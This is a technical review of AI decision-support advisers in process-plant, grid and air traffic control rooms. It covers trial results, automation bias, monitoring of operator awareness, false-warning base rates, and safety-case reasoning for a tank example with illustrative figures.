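An AI system should give no explanation when the operator has time only for a drilled response. If only one safe action is left and it works for every likely fault, an explanation can only delay it. The plant has to confirm in advance, for each emergency, that such an action exists. It also has to accept some unnecessary shutdowns, since an operator who acts on a drill will sometimes stop a pump that could have kept running.

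### The tank with ten minutes, three minutes and 45 seconds left

These figures are illustrative and continue the earlier example, in which the pressure falls by 6 mbar a minute and setting the valve takes two minutes.

With ten minutes left and the pressure 60 mbar above the limit, the operator can still understand the cause, the assumption behind the advice and the likely effect of each action. The screen could show the readings and the question "controller or source?" before the adviser's diagnosis, then show the diagnosis anyway if the operator hasn't answered within 20 seconds. Waiting 20 seconds would raise the time required to 380 seconds and the chance of running out of time from 3.7% to about 5%. The delay may be worthwhile if the question stops operators from adopting a wrong diagnosis, which the plant can test with deliberately wrong diagnoses. An operator who is unsure can halve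 the pump speed first, and the adviser then has to calculate a new valve setting. There is no time for a general account of how the adviser works, which belongs in training.

Suppose three minutes are left and the pressure is 18 mbar above the limit. An operator could reach this point by taking five minutes to decide, opening the valve to a dead source and seeing two minutes later that the pressure was still falling. Only one minute remains before it is too late to rely on another valve setting. The operator can take in one recommendation, one reading and the difference between two outcomes, but probably cannot rebuild the diagnosis. The screen should drop the question about the operator's own view and show the supply pressure beside two options, setting the valve or stopping the pump. The operator should stop the pump if the supply pressure is low or the reading seems doubtful. Halving the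 pump's speed would extend the three minutes to six, which is useful if the plant badly needs the feed and the backup supply is already starting.

**With 45 seconds left, the pressure is 4.5 mbar above the limit.** The deadline for the valve passed 75 seconds ago. The screen should show only "Stop the pump now", in the same words and place as in the drills. The operator has time to understand what to do and whether it has worked, but not why the nitrogen failed. The flow from the pump is the quickest way to confirm that it has worked, because a gauge that can be wrong by 1 mbar may take more than ten seconds to show that the pressure has stopped falling.

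An operator who has only just heard the alarm may not even manage to stop the pump in time, since the time budget allows three minutes to notice and diagnose the fault. The plant therefore needs an automatic trip that stops the pump if nobody has. Once the pump has stopped and the pressure is steady, the adviser can show its full explanation, and the operator has time to check it before restarting the pump.

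## Results of control-room trials with AI advisers

Most of the experiments on time pressure used puzzles, photographs or other short tasks. Control-room trials are closer to the real job, because participants have to watch a whole process, find the fault and work the controls while conditions keep changing. There are few such trials. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) analysed 25 studies from 2015 to 2025 that dealt with awareness, trust or explainability. Twenty covered awareness and seven covered explainability. Only three covered awareness, trust and explainability together, and two of those describe the same experiment.

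### The formaldehyde plant

That experiment is the CISC project's trial of the adviser from the tank example. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compares two of the trial's four groups, with 48 volunteers in all, mostly students. On average, they rated their familiarity with the process industry at 3 out of 5 and with control rooms at 2.

Both groups ran the same simulated plant, which had 80 alarms plus some irrelevant ones. They had an overview of the process, detailed diagrams of each section, a list of alarms and an on-screen procedure for every alarm. The 25 people in one group also had the adviser's suggestion box, and the other 23 had no adviser.

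Each participant dealt with three scenarios, which lasted 15 to 18 minutes each:

1. The tank's pressure controller fails, as in the tank example.
2. The nitrogen source fails, also as in the tank example. The backup takes two minutes to start.
3. A temperature controller fails in another part of the plant. Adjusting the cooling water doesn't help, so the participant calls a supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment. Until the repair is finished, the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating while more alarms arrive.

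The researchers logged every action, asked SPAM questions during each run, and had participants fill in SART and a workload questionnaire afterwards. Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch.

### Faster action, similar outcomes

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the average times of 21 people from each group.

| Scenario | First action, without → with adviser | Final adjustment, without → with adviser |
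|---|---|---|
| Controller fails | 276 → 107 s | 339 → 259 s |
| Nitrogen source fails | 267 → 63 s | 361 → 155 s |
| Temperature controller fails, many alarms | 190 → 117 s | 788 → 680 s |

The group with the adviser was faster in all six comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only three, which were the first action in both tank scenarios and the final adjustment when the nitrogen source failed.

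Much of the gain may come from the earlier warning. The adviser could identify the cause before an alarm sounded, while operators without it had to notice the trend or wait for the alarm. An early alarm with no advice might have given operators about the same extra time, but the experiment had no group to test this.

When the controller failed, people with the adviser lost part of their head start because they took 152 seconds to get from the first action to the final adjustment, compared with 63 seconds for those without it. They may have kept moving the valve as the adviser updated its recommended setting.

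Times also varied more when people had the adviser. In the same scenario, the standard deviation of the time to first action was 131 seconds with the adviser and 46 seconds without it. Some people evidently gained much less than the average suggests, and a plant's time budget has to allow for its slower operators.

The researchers graded overall performance by how quickly participants cleared the low-pressure alarm. The fastest quarter counted as optimal, the next quarter as good and everyone else as poor. The group with the adviser got better grades in the tank scenarios, although the result for the failed source was borderline. These grades measure speed relative to other participants, so even a safe response could count as poor.

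Plant outcomes, which matter more, were nearly the same in both groups, according to *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the preprint that supplied the tank example. A run could end safely, or it could end with air in the tank, a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor. But the experiment was too small to rule out a worthwhile safety benefit. If an adviser halved the share of bad endings from 20% to 10%, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

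### Lower awareness scores

People with the adviser scored lower on the SPAM questions. The difference was significant for monitoring, intervention and the combined score, but not for planning. None of the ten SART ratings differed significantly between the groups.

The preprint by Abbas and colleagues reports increased situational awareness in its abstract but lower scores in its results section. The journal version has the same contradiction and repeats the claim of increased awareness in its conclusion. The lower scores are more credible, because Mietkiewicz and colleagues give the statistical tests behind them. Both versions also print a SART formula that subtracts supply from demand and leaves out the understanding ratings. If the researchers used this formula, a lower SART score would not mean lower awareness.

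The preprint and the journal version also differ on overall performance. The preprint reports better performance without the adviser, while the journal version reports better performance with it. The journal version is more plausible, since the performance grade depends on recovery time and the group with the adviser recovered faster. Both versions report 47 participants, but their groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48.

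The evidence that the adviser reduced workload is weak. Of the six ratings in the workload questionnaire, only frustration was significantly lower with the adviser. Even if the adviser had no effect, six independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. The overall workload score did not differ significantly. Heart rate was lower with the adviser, but the result was borderline and came from 31 people.

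Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that over-reliance lowered awareness, because people who work through the full procedures take longer but learn more about the situation. The eye-tracking data and logs fit this explanation. People with the adviser looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures, and opened fewer of the detailed plant diagrams.

Other results in the same data don't fit well with the idea that relying on the adviser was the whole problem. Among people who had the adviser, those who stayed closer to its recommended settings tended to score higher on the SPAM questions, as did those who rated the advice as more explainable. These are exploratory correlations from a long list, so some may be due to chance, and people who understood the plant better may have found the advice easier to follow.

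The timing of the SPAM questions could also explain part of the gap, because the group with the adviser could get its first question several minutes earlier, when less of the fault had developed. People who had more alarms also tended to score higher. The group with the adviser had fewer alarms, so it may have scored lower partly because it had prevented more of the emergency and had less to describe.

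### The alarm flood

The adviser helped least in the scenario with the most alarms. The group with the adviser did not take its first action or make its final adjustment significantly sooner than the group without it, and overall performance did not differ significantly. The group with the adviser was also less accurate than in the earlier scenarios and reported a higher workload. Abbas and colleagues examined four of its members individually and found that they strayed further from the recommended settings and opened more procedures during the alarm flood.

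The advice was part of the difficulty, because the recommended setting for the reactor's cooling system kept rising and falling, and participants had to keep adjusting the setting to match while they dealt with the alarms. Abbas and colleagues propose either automating such a task fully or leaving it to the operator without precise recommendations. Automating it seems better where testing shows that the automatic control is safe, because an operator who only copies numbers from one box to another has no time left to judge them.

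Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend the adviser for situations where time pressure keeps operators from using the full procedures. Their results only partly support this, since the adviser made no significant difference in their most demanding scenario. That scenario had many alarms, but it also involved a different fault and a call for outside help, so the alarms may not explain the result. A plant could isolate the effect of the alarms by running the same tank fault with and without a flood of other alarms.

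### A grid expert with a prototype

In the formaldehyde experiment, the advice was good and the participants were inexperienced. A trial at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States had the opposite combination. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested an early prototype called ACAT in a realistic replica of a grid control room. The only participant was an expert in the field, so the trial is best read as a case study.

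The task was contingency analysis, which means working out what would happen if a line, transformer or other equipment failed, and changing the grid so that the failure would do no harm. ACAT uses a neural network to recommend these changes. After a training session, the participant solved seven problems with and without ACAT over three part-days.

On four of the seven problems, including the hardest, the participant took longer with ACAT than on the first attempt without it. One of these took 918 seconds with ACAT and 468 without, even though the participant had already solved it before using the tool. The trial's manual allows 15 minutes to correct a dangerously low voltage, so a delay of that size could matter. The other three problems took less time with ACAT, but the participant solved one of them from memory. A statistical test found no reliable effect of ACAT on completion time.

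The participant said that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem without it. ACAT identified parts of the grid by number, although operators know them by name. It too often recommended cutting off customers' power, which operators do only as a last resort. The participant solved every problem without doing so. ACAT did not suggest common remedies such as switching lines or starting idle power plants.

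On five of the seven problems, the participant's average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. The lowest-rated statement about understanding the system was "I understand how ACAT will assist me with decisions I have to make". The designers could fix the names and numbers quickly, but a clearer screen would not make the advice to cut off customers more suitable.

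ACAT may still have helped at times. On the problem that took 918 seconds, the participant's final solution required about half as much change to the grid as the earlier one. Wenskovitch and colleagues treat this as evidence that the tool helped, but practice may also explain it.

On another problem, the participant found a complete solution with ACAT in a test copy of the grid, then left out a step when applying it to the simulated live grid. The participant was confident that the step was unnecessary, but without it the grid still exceeded some operating limits. Asking the participant what result they expected, just before they acted, might have revealed the mistake.

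### Air traffic controllers and students

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested a visual explanation at ENAC, a school for controllers and pilots in Toulouse. They recruited 11 experts, mostly instructors, with an average of 15 years' experience, and 10 students who had almost finished their training. An AI system proposed new routes for aircraft that would otherwise come too close to each other.

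Each participant used two versions of the display. The plain version showed the proposed routes and the orders to give. The other added a heatmap, with green areas where an aircraft could safely go and red areas where it would come within 7 nautical miles of another. Participants did a warm-up run and a measured run with each version, in a session lasting less than 90 minutes.

Brain-activity recordings suggested a lower workload with the heatmap. The effect was significant but accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the measure, which varied far more between people than between displays. Participants were also more willing to use the version with the heatmap, but the heatmap made no significant difference to how much they thought the tool would improve their work. With either version, students expected a larger improvement than experts did.

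The interviews were less favourable. Experts preferred the plain version and worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants considered the heatmap more useful for training and planning than for live control. When the AI system's proposal differed from their own, some controllers, especially students, began to doubt a solution they had already worked out.

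The lower workload could mean that the heatmap made proposals easier to check, or that participants checked them less. The researchers asked participants to rate their own comprehension and awareness, but neither rating can distinguish these possibilities. The researchers designed the heatmap to answer questions such as whether an aircraft can turn left when the AI system recommends turning right. These questions have correct answers, so another trial could ask controllers to answer them and score the results.

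### Nuclear plants and language models

Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 nuclear trial in which Hsieh and colleagues gave 32 graduate students a system that helped them find the right procedure for an abnormal event. The system cut both errors and decision time by 25%. Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that the trial did not assess situational awareness.

Researchers can recruit working operators for such studies. In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026), 33 licensed nuclear operators and 8 other people with extensive simulator training worked in teams of two or three on a simulated leak in a steam generator. The study tested a method of evaluating awareness, but a similar group could test an AI adviser.

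Work on advisers that use language models has concentrated on building them. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes one for an experimental facility. An operator can ask whether it is safe to increase reactor power, and the software adds live readings to the question before the model answers. According to the paper, this gives the model "complete situational awareness". The operator may still know very little about the reactor's state, particularly if they ask the model instead of looking at the readings.

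*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) surveys similar tools for power grids. One of them, GAIA, leaves final decisions to human dispatchers. Others turn plain-language requests into calculations run by established grid software, which makes the model less likely to invent a result. The survey stresses that operators need to understand the assumptions and calculations behind a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself. A trial would be needed to show whether operators understand all of these.

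At least one grid control room already uses an AI adviser. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, which offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded parts of the grid, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. A tool in regular use lets researchers study operators who have months of experience with it.

### Gaps in the evidence

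None of the three main trials measured whether participants understood the explanations.

| Trial | Who took part | Was the advice ever wrong? | Was understanding tested? | Time with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formaldehyde plant | 48 people, mostly students | No planted errors, but some early advice was mistaken | No, only rated | Three runs of 15–18 minutes |
| Power grid | One expert | No planted errors, but often unsuitable | No, only rated | Parts of three days |
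| Air traffic | 11 experts and 10 students | No planted errors, but it sometimes conflicted with controllers' own solutions | No, only rated | Less than 90 minutes |

The researchers missed a chance to examine who acted on the adviser's mistaken advice in the formaldehyde experiment and who realised that it was wrong. When the nitrogen source failed, the adviser's model first identified the control valve as the cause, then corrected the diagnosis after about 10 seconds. In the third scenario, the adviser first recommended adjusting the cooling water, which could not solve the problem.

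Instead, they counted any departure from the adviser's setting as a participant error, because they considered its settings close to ideal. If a trial planted errors in the adviser's settings, participants who followed the bad advice would score best on this measure.

Trust ratings could not replace observing what participants did. In the formaldehyde experiment, one participant relied on the written procedures and failed, yet gave the adviser a higher trust score than another participant who had followed its advice. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the first participant thought the advice would have worked.

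### Speed and awareness

Participants acted faster but had lower measured awareness only in the formaldehyde experiment. In the grid trial, the participant was usually slower with the tool, and the air traffic researchers did not test awareness with questions. The evidence for this pattern therefore comes from one group, mostly students, who used one adviser for less than an hour.

The result shows that operators can act sooner while scoring worse on questions about the process, so a plant that wants to rely on an adviser cannot use short response times as evidence of awareness. It does not show that the lower awareness was dangerous, because the advice was mostly good and people who followed it did not need to know as much.

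A loss of awareness matters more when the advice is wrong more often. In the illustrative time budget for the tank, a warning one minute earlier cuts the chance of running out of time by 2.4 percentage points, from 3.7% to 1.3%. Suppose the adviser also makes operators less attentive, so that they catch 40% of wrong recommendations instead of 80%, and that both kinds of failure are equally harmful. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong, operators accept bad advice in an extra 0.8% of emergencies, and the adviser still does more good than harm. If one in ten is wrong, the increase is 4 percentage points and the adviser does more harm than good. The two effects balance when 6% of recommendations are wrong.

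The plant would need to measure these rates with its own operators, because rates measured with students could be too high or too low. Experienced operators may notice bad advice that students would accept, but they also have more skill to lose if the adviser does the diagnosis for them.

A useful trial for the tank would compare operators with the existing alarms, with an earlier alarm, and with both the earlier alarm and the adviser. Everyone would answer the same questions at the same point in the fault. In some runs the nitrogen source would fail while the adviser wrongly identified the controller as the cause, and the researchers would count how many people in each group opened the valve and waited. If the earlier alarm alone produced most of the gain in speed, the plant could get that gain without the risk of bad advice. Repeating the trial after several months would show whether operators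 learn to check the adviser or gradually stop checking.

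## Watching for lost awareness during operation

Besides testing operators in a simulator, the plant needs a way to notice during a shift that an operator has lost track of what is happening. An operator who passed the simulator test in March was rested, expected trouble and had working instruments. The same operator may face the real fault in November, at four in the morning after several night shifts, with the nitrogen supply gauge awaiting repair. By then the adviser's software may have changed, and after months of good advice the operator may have become less likely to check it.

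### What a plant can observe

Most control systems can log which screens an operator opens, which alarms they acknowledge or silence, and every change they make to a valve or pump. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) examined whether these records can predict mistakes, partly because people may find eye trackers and other wearable sensors intrusive in daily work.

Logs of what operators open on their screens are hard to interpret. Amazu and colleagues suggest that opening extra process diagrams may be a sign of good awareness, and opening many procedures a sign of poor awareness. But an operator who opens only one diagram may know where to look, or may have settled on the wrong fault. A better display can also leave less evidence. With the nitrogen supply pressure on the tank's first screen, operators no longer have to open another screen to see it, so the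 log cannot show whether they checked it.

An eye tracker could show where operators looked. Signals from the body are harder to interpret. In the preprint on the CISC experiment, Abbas and colleagues report that participants with the adviser had higher skin conductance but a lower pulse. Higher skin conductance usually goes with more arousal and a lower pulse with less, so a supervisor watching both could not easily tell whether someone was struggling.

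Other signs appear only over many decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper about software agents, suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. It also suggests inserting known errors into the AI's live output, but in a process plant an operator who missed one could cause an accident.

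Short questions built into the work give more direct evidence. For example, the operator could be required to enter whether the nitrogen supply is normal or low before moving the nitrogen valve. Answering takes a few seconds, and software can compare the answer with the live reading. In a simulator the analyst knows the true state of the plant, but in operation the software has only the instrument readings, so it could mark a correct answer wrong if the supply gauge has frozen.

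### Predicting failure second by second

The CISC researchers combined their records in a hidden Markov model. This kind of model assumes that a situation is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly, and infers the state from things that people can observe. Abbas and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

1. They collected process readings, alarms and operator actions for every second of each run, and condensed them into four combined measures.
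2. They fitted a model with three hidden states, a number that tuning software had selected. Each state has a typical pattern of measurements and a set of probabilities for what state comes next.
3. The model assigned a state to every second of each run.
4. They compared the states with the outcomes. One state appeared in the runs of participants who failed and never in the runs of those who succeeded, so they treated it as a warning of failure.

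To use such a model live, software repeats one calculation each time new data arrive:

P(state now) ∝ P(new data | state now) × Σ P(state now | previous state) × P(previous state)

A two-state version for the tank shows how evidence builds up. Suppose the model gives a 10% chance that the operator is losing track. Over a minute, an operator who is losing track has a 90% chance of staying that way, and one who is coping has a 5% chance of starting to lose track. Before any new data, the chance is therefore 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%. The operator then goes a minute without opening any process diagram, which 80% of operators who are losing track would do but only 30% of those who are coping. That raises the chance to 29%, and a second minute like it raises the chance to 53%. (All these figures are illustrative.)

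In the alarm-flood scenario, Abbas and colleagues report that the model predicted failure with 95.8% accuracy and that the warning state appeared well before the failure. But they chose the warning state using outcomes they already knew, and they left testing live predictions to future research. The accuracy figure therefore measures how well the model separates past failures from past successes, which is easier than predicting what a new operator will do.

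The model's inputs also include process readings. A reactor's temperature rises before it overheats, so a model that includes the temperature can predict failure without using any data about the operator. Before a plant concludes that such a model detects lost awareness, it should compare the model's predictions with a simple forecast from the process readings alone.

### Predicting failure from whole runs

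Amazu and colleagues used data from 87 participants in the wider experiment, each of whom ran three scenarios. The models' inputs were totals for a whole run, such as the number of alarms and the number of diagrams opened, plus the scenario and the kind of support the participant had. The best model was a Bayesian network, which estimates how common each pattern is among failures and successes and allows for links between the inputs. It predicted the outcome correctly in 89.5% of runs and identified 78% of the failures. Of the failures it predicted, 84% were real. Logistic regression, a simpler method, was correct in 86% of runs.

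The number of alarms was the most informative input, followed by the scenario. The time to the first action had no detectable connection with failure.

The researchers validated the network by randomly splitting the runs 1,000 times, each time fitting the model to one part and testing it on the rest, about 82 runs. This is a better test than matching states to known outcomes, but random splits of this kind do not keep one person's runs together, so the model could have trained on other runs by the people it was tested on. Another weakness is that the totals include events from late in the run. In the reactor scenario, a run counted as a failure if it reached the highest temperature alarm, and that alarm would also add to the alarm count.

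Much of the 89.5% accuracy may come from knowing which scenario was running. Participants nearly always succeeded with the failed pressure controller and usually failed in the alarm flood. Based on the network's success rates for each scenario, predicting failure in every alarm flood and success everywhere else would be right about 82% of the time. The operators' behaviour therefore accounts for only part of the accuracy. Amazu and colleagues acknowledge that their models are static and plan to develop ones that update during a run.

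### Why most warnings will be false

Even a very accurate predictor gives mostly false warnings if failure is rare. Suppose that 2% of episodes go wrong, and that the predictor is right 95% of the time both for episodes that go wrong and for those that go well. In 1,000 episodes:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode goes wrong | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Episode goes well | 49 | 931 | 980 |
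| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 warnings (28%) are correct. The predictor catches nearly every failure, but there are far more good episodes than failures, so a 5% error rate produces more false warnings than true ones.

Simulator experiments understate the problem of false alarms because researchers make the scenarios hard enough for many people to fail. More than a quarter of the test runs in Amazu and colleagues' study were failures, which is why 84% of the predicted failures were real. If the same model caught the same share of failures and wrongly flagged the same share of successful episodes in a plant where 2% of episodes go wrong, only about 21% of its warnings would be correct.

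Running a predictor all the time produces more false warnings. If it checks the operator every minute of a 12-hour shift and gives a false warning in one check in 1,000, it will produce about two false warnings every three shifts. The plant can avoid most of these by starting the predictor only after an alarm or after the adviser has detected a fault.

A warning that is right 28% of the time can still be useful if responding unnecessarily does little harm. There are about 2.6 false warnings for every true one, so a response that always works is worthwhile if the benefit of preventing one failure outweighs the harm of 2.6 unnecessary responses. A question on the screen easily meets that condition, but a shutdown of the whole plant may not.

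The operator's answer also helps to decide the next step. Suppose that 80% of operators who are about to fail get the nitrogen supply question wrong, compared with 10% of the others. About 15 of the 19 failing operators would then answer wrongly, along with 5 of the 49 who were coping, so about three-quarters of those with both a warning and a wrong answer would be about to fail. The other four failing operators would answer correctly, so the plant still needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the question.

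### When the operator and the adviser disagree

A predictor of failure does not show what the operator has misunderstood. Wen, Amin and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Situation Awareness Conflict Risk between Human and AI*, propose a method for detecting that a person and an AI system interpret the same process differently. It has six steps:

1. Watch the process for anything that could mislead either side, such as a sensor fault, a cyberattack or a human mistake.
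2. Classify the possible conflict by whether the trouble lies in the readings, in their interpretation or in both.
3. Estimate how probable each interpretation is for the person and for the AI, and calculate the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Convert the distance into a probability of conflict.
5. Estimate the severity, which rises slowly at first and then exponentially as the distance grows.
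6. Combine probability and severity into a risk, and raise an alarm if it reaches 0.5.

The distance is a cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities fits another. For the tank, a simple version can be calculated from just the adviser's probabilities and the operator's answer to "controller or source?". If the adviser gives the controller an 80% probability and the operator is sure it is the controller, the distance is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If the operator is sure it is the source, the distance is −ln 0.2, or 1.61.

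Wen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vessel that separates oil from gas. The "AI" and the "human" were both automatic controllers, one more sophisticated than the other, and the researchers added faults over 3,000 seconds. With only ordinary measurement errors, the risk stayed below 0.5. A sensor fault raised it sharply, and adding an error in the AI's logic raised it further. No person took part, so the researchers did not have to find out what an operator thinks, which is the hardest problem. The risk also depends on settings they chose, so a plant could not simply adopt their threshold.

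Disagreement between the operator and the adviser is a reason to look again, whoever is right. If the tank operator's diagnosis is "source" and the adviser's is "controller", the screen should direct attention to the nitrogen supply pressure and flow, which can settle the matter. Agreement is less informative, because an operator who has accepted a wrong diagnosis also agrees with the adviser and would score as perfectly safe.

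### Responses, from weakest to strongest

Abbas and colleagues suggest using predictions to support the operator or a supervisor, to check the operator's actions, or to offer automatic control. They did not test any of these responses, so the order below rests on reasoning from the tank example.

| Response | For the tank | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the operator | Ask whether the nitrogen supply is normal or low | Takes attention, and operators may learn to click through it |
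| Simplify the display | Hide minor alarms and return to the first screen | May hide the reading that would reveal a second fault |
| Call a second person | A colleague diagnoses the fault independently | Takes minutes, and both people may trust the same bad gauge |
| Slow the process | Halve the pump speed | Less feed, and the valve needs a new setting |
| Go to a safe state | Stop the pump | Interrupts production |

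Some indirect evidence supports simplifying the display. In Amazu and colleagues' alarm-flood scenario, participants whose system prioritised alarms made significantly fewer errors than participants whose system did not. The estimated chance of success was 52% with prioritisation and 22% without it in the Bayesian network, but 38% and 31% in the logistic regression. Each participant had the same alarm system throughout, so these results don't show how people respond when a display changes during operation. A screen that suddenly rearranges itself in an emergency could confuse operators, so they would need to practise with it.

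The second person should see the readings before hearing the first operator's diagnosis, or they may adopt the same mistake. They also need enough time to assess the readings. If a colleague arrives 240 seconds after the tank alarm and takes three minutes to reach a view, only one minute is left before the 480-second deadline for starting the valve response. If the operator halves the pump speed when the colleague arrives, the six minutes left to complete the response become twelve, and seven minutes are left before the new starting deadline after the colleague reaches a view. Slowing the pump is a stronger response than calling for help, but here it should come first because it gives the colleague enough time to be useful.

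The predictor can reasonably trigger the prompt and the call. But the pump should stop when two minutes remain even if the predictor detects no problem with the operator, because that rule doesn't depend on guessing the operator's state of mind.

### Handing control to the AI

Abbas and colleagues propose letting the AI take over from the operator when the model predicts a high workload, reduced awareness or imminent failure, provided the operator confirms it. This confirmation adds little protection, because an operator who has lost track of the process is badly placed to judge whether the AI should control it.

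Evidence that the AI gives good advice does not show that it can safely act alone. An operator can ignore advice that appears only for a moment, such as the CISC adviser's misdiagnosis of the failed nitrogen source, but an automatic controller could act on it.

The AI may also be least reliable when operators need it most, because a frozen gauge or an unfamiliar fault can mislead both. Of the 68 warnings in the table, 19 would end in failure if the operator kept control. If the AI took over each time, a 2% failure rate would mean one or two failures, and a 20% rate in these harder cases would mean about 14. Above 28%, leaving the operator in control would lead to fewer failures. The AI's average error rate over all its recommendations would not show how often it fails in these cases.

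The plant would have to test the AI as a controller on the faults that confuse operators, compare it with the simpler option of stopping the pump, and show that the operator can take back control. Automatic control is easier to justify when a task needs faster adjustments than a person can make and no safe state is readily available.

### Change over months

Automation bias and loss of skill both develop with use, so an afternoon's trial can miss them. Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to the oversight of AI. The research they review mostly concerns tasks such as writing and programming, so it gives reason to look for the effect in control rooms but does not show how large it would be there. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan that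 an AI is carrying out. A tank operator's task falls between the two, because the adviser takes no action itself but the operator has only minutes to judge its advice.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of AI assistance dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they use it. They describe the evidence on loss of skill as only beginning to emerge, and propose separating four effects. Suppose operators make these shares of correct decisions in a simulator:

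| Experience with the adviser | Adviser on for this test? | Correct decisions (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 70% |
| None | Yes | 78% |
| Six months | Yes | 74% |
| Six months | No | 62% |

- The immediate effect is what the adviser does for a first-time user, here a gain of 8 points.
- The habituation effect is the difference between regular and first-time users when both have the adviser, here a loss of 4 points.
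- The global effect compares regular users with people who have never had the adviser, and is the sum of the other two, here a gain of 4 points.
- The skilling effect compares the same two groups when neither has the adviser, here a loss of 8 points.

A study that measured only the global effect would show that the adviser helps, but not that operators now perform worse when it fails than they did before they had it. With these figures, the plant still gains on average unless the adviser is unavailable in more than a third of emergencies, but the same fault may both cause an emergency and disable the adviser.

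Wang and Baiocchi recommend measuring all four effects by randomly assigning people to several schedules. Some people always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. Switching the AI on and off at random for each decision is simpler, but the estimate is biased if earlier use affects later decisions. For example, a person working without the AI today may still have habits from using it yesterday.

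A study with five time periods needs ten schedules and therefore at least ten operators, but ten operators are far too few for a precise result. Several plants could pool their data and introduce the adviser to different crews at different times. The crews still waiting for it would serve as the comparison group, and every crew could take simulator tests both with and without it. The design assumes the AI does not change, so a major software update would interrupt the study.

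A negative habituation effect may mean that operators have come to accept all the advice, or that they have grown tired of it and started to ignore it. Planting errors in the simulator can show which has happened. If operators accept more wrong advice than they did six months ago, automation bias is growing and they need practice at checking. If they reject more correct advice, they are losing confidence in the adviser and may need one that interrupts less often.

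Mitchell and colleagues recommend protecting skills through regular work without AI, breaks, and rotation between tasks. The tank's operators could diagnose simulated nitrogen faults with the adviser switched off. Nobody has established how often they would need to do this, so a plant should start with frequent sessions and lengthen the interval only if operators' scores do not fall.

### Objections to being monitored

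Operators have good reasons to object to live monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge people's performance. Abbas and colleagues warn that telling supervisors about an operator's state raises ethical questions. A pulse sensor could also reveal a medical condition unrelated to the job.

The base-rate calculation strengthens the objection, because if 72% of warnings are false, a supervisor who treats each one as a sign of poor work will usually be wrong. Some operators may also receive more false warnings than others, since software trained on data from students can misclassify an experienced operator who opens few screens as inattentive.

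Monitoring can also make its own evidence less reliable. Operators who know that the software counts how often they open the supply screen may open it without reading it, just to improve their record. They may also hide uncertainty or delay calling a colleague if they expect a warning to count against them.

A plant can reduce these problems by agreeing on the rules with operators before collecting any data. It could use existing logs instead of wearable sensors, show each warning to the operator first, and delete individual predictions once the episode is over. It could use crew-level results to improve displays and training, and rule out using the predictions for discipline or pay.

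## Making and judging the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The plant's engineers write it, and a reviewer who had no part in the design looks for weaknesses. For the tank, the main claim might be that in at least 90% of cases where the nitrogen flow fails while the pump is running, an operator with the adviser will stop the pressure falling before air can enter. The claim needs limits, such as the highest liquid level, the smallest crew on shift and the version of the adviser's software, because the evidence holds only for the conditions in which the plant collected it.

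### The argument for the tank

The main claim depends on several smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| There is enough time | Gas balance, timed simulator runs | The tank may be fuller than in those runs |
| The operator knows the state of the tank | Correct answers to the critical probe questions | Operators expect trouble in a simulator |
| The operator understands the explanation | Prediction questions, planted errors | Engineers can plant only the errors they think of |
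| The explanation is faithful | Tests that vary the adviser's inputs | A software update may change what drives the advice |
| Something catches bad advice | Supply pressure on the screen, gas-balance check | The check and the adviser may use the same faulty gauge |
| All this stays true | Repeat tests every six months | Skills may fade sooner |

The reviewer should spend the most time on the last column. The plant can answer a doubt with more evidence, a narrower claim, or protection that works even if the doubt is justified.

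The doubt about the liquid level is serious enough to invalidate the safety case. In the fuller tank, the operator has 300 seconds for a response that takes 360, and would run out of time in about two-thirds of emergencies. If the tank is that full for a tenth of the time, the average chance of running out of time rises from 3.7% to about 10%, which uses up the whole allowance. All the tank's figures are still illustrative. More training would not help much, so the plant has to cap the level or install a trip that stops the pump automatically.

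### Combining the errors

The 3.7% from the time budget covers only operators who run out of time. Others have enough time but do the wrong thing, for example because they misread the advice. Suppose that 2% of operators with enough time make such a mistake. The total chance of failure is then

P = 1 − (1 − time failure) × (1 − judgement error) = 1 − 0.963 × 0.98 ≈ 5.6%

| Illustrative case | Time failure | Judgement error | Total |
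|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 3.7% | 2% | 5.6% |
| Explanation takes a minute longer | 9.0% | 2% | 10.8% |
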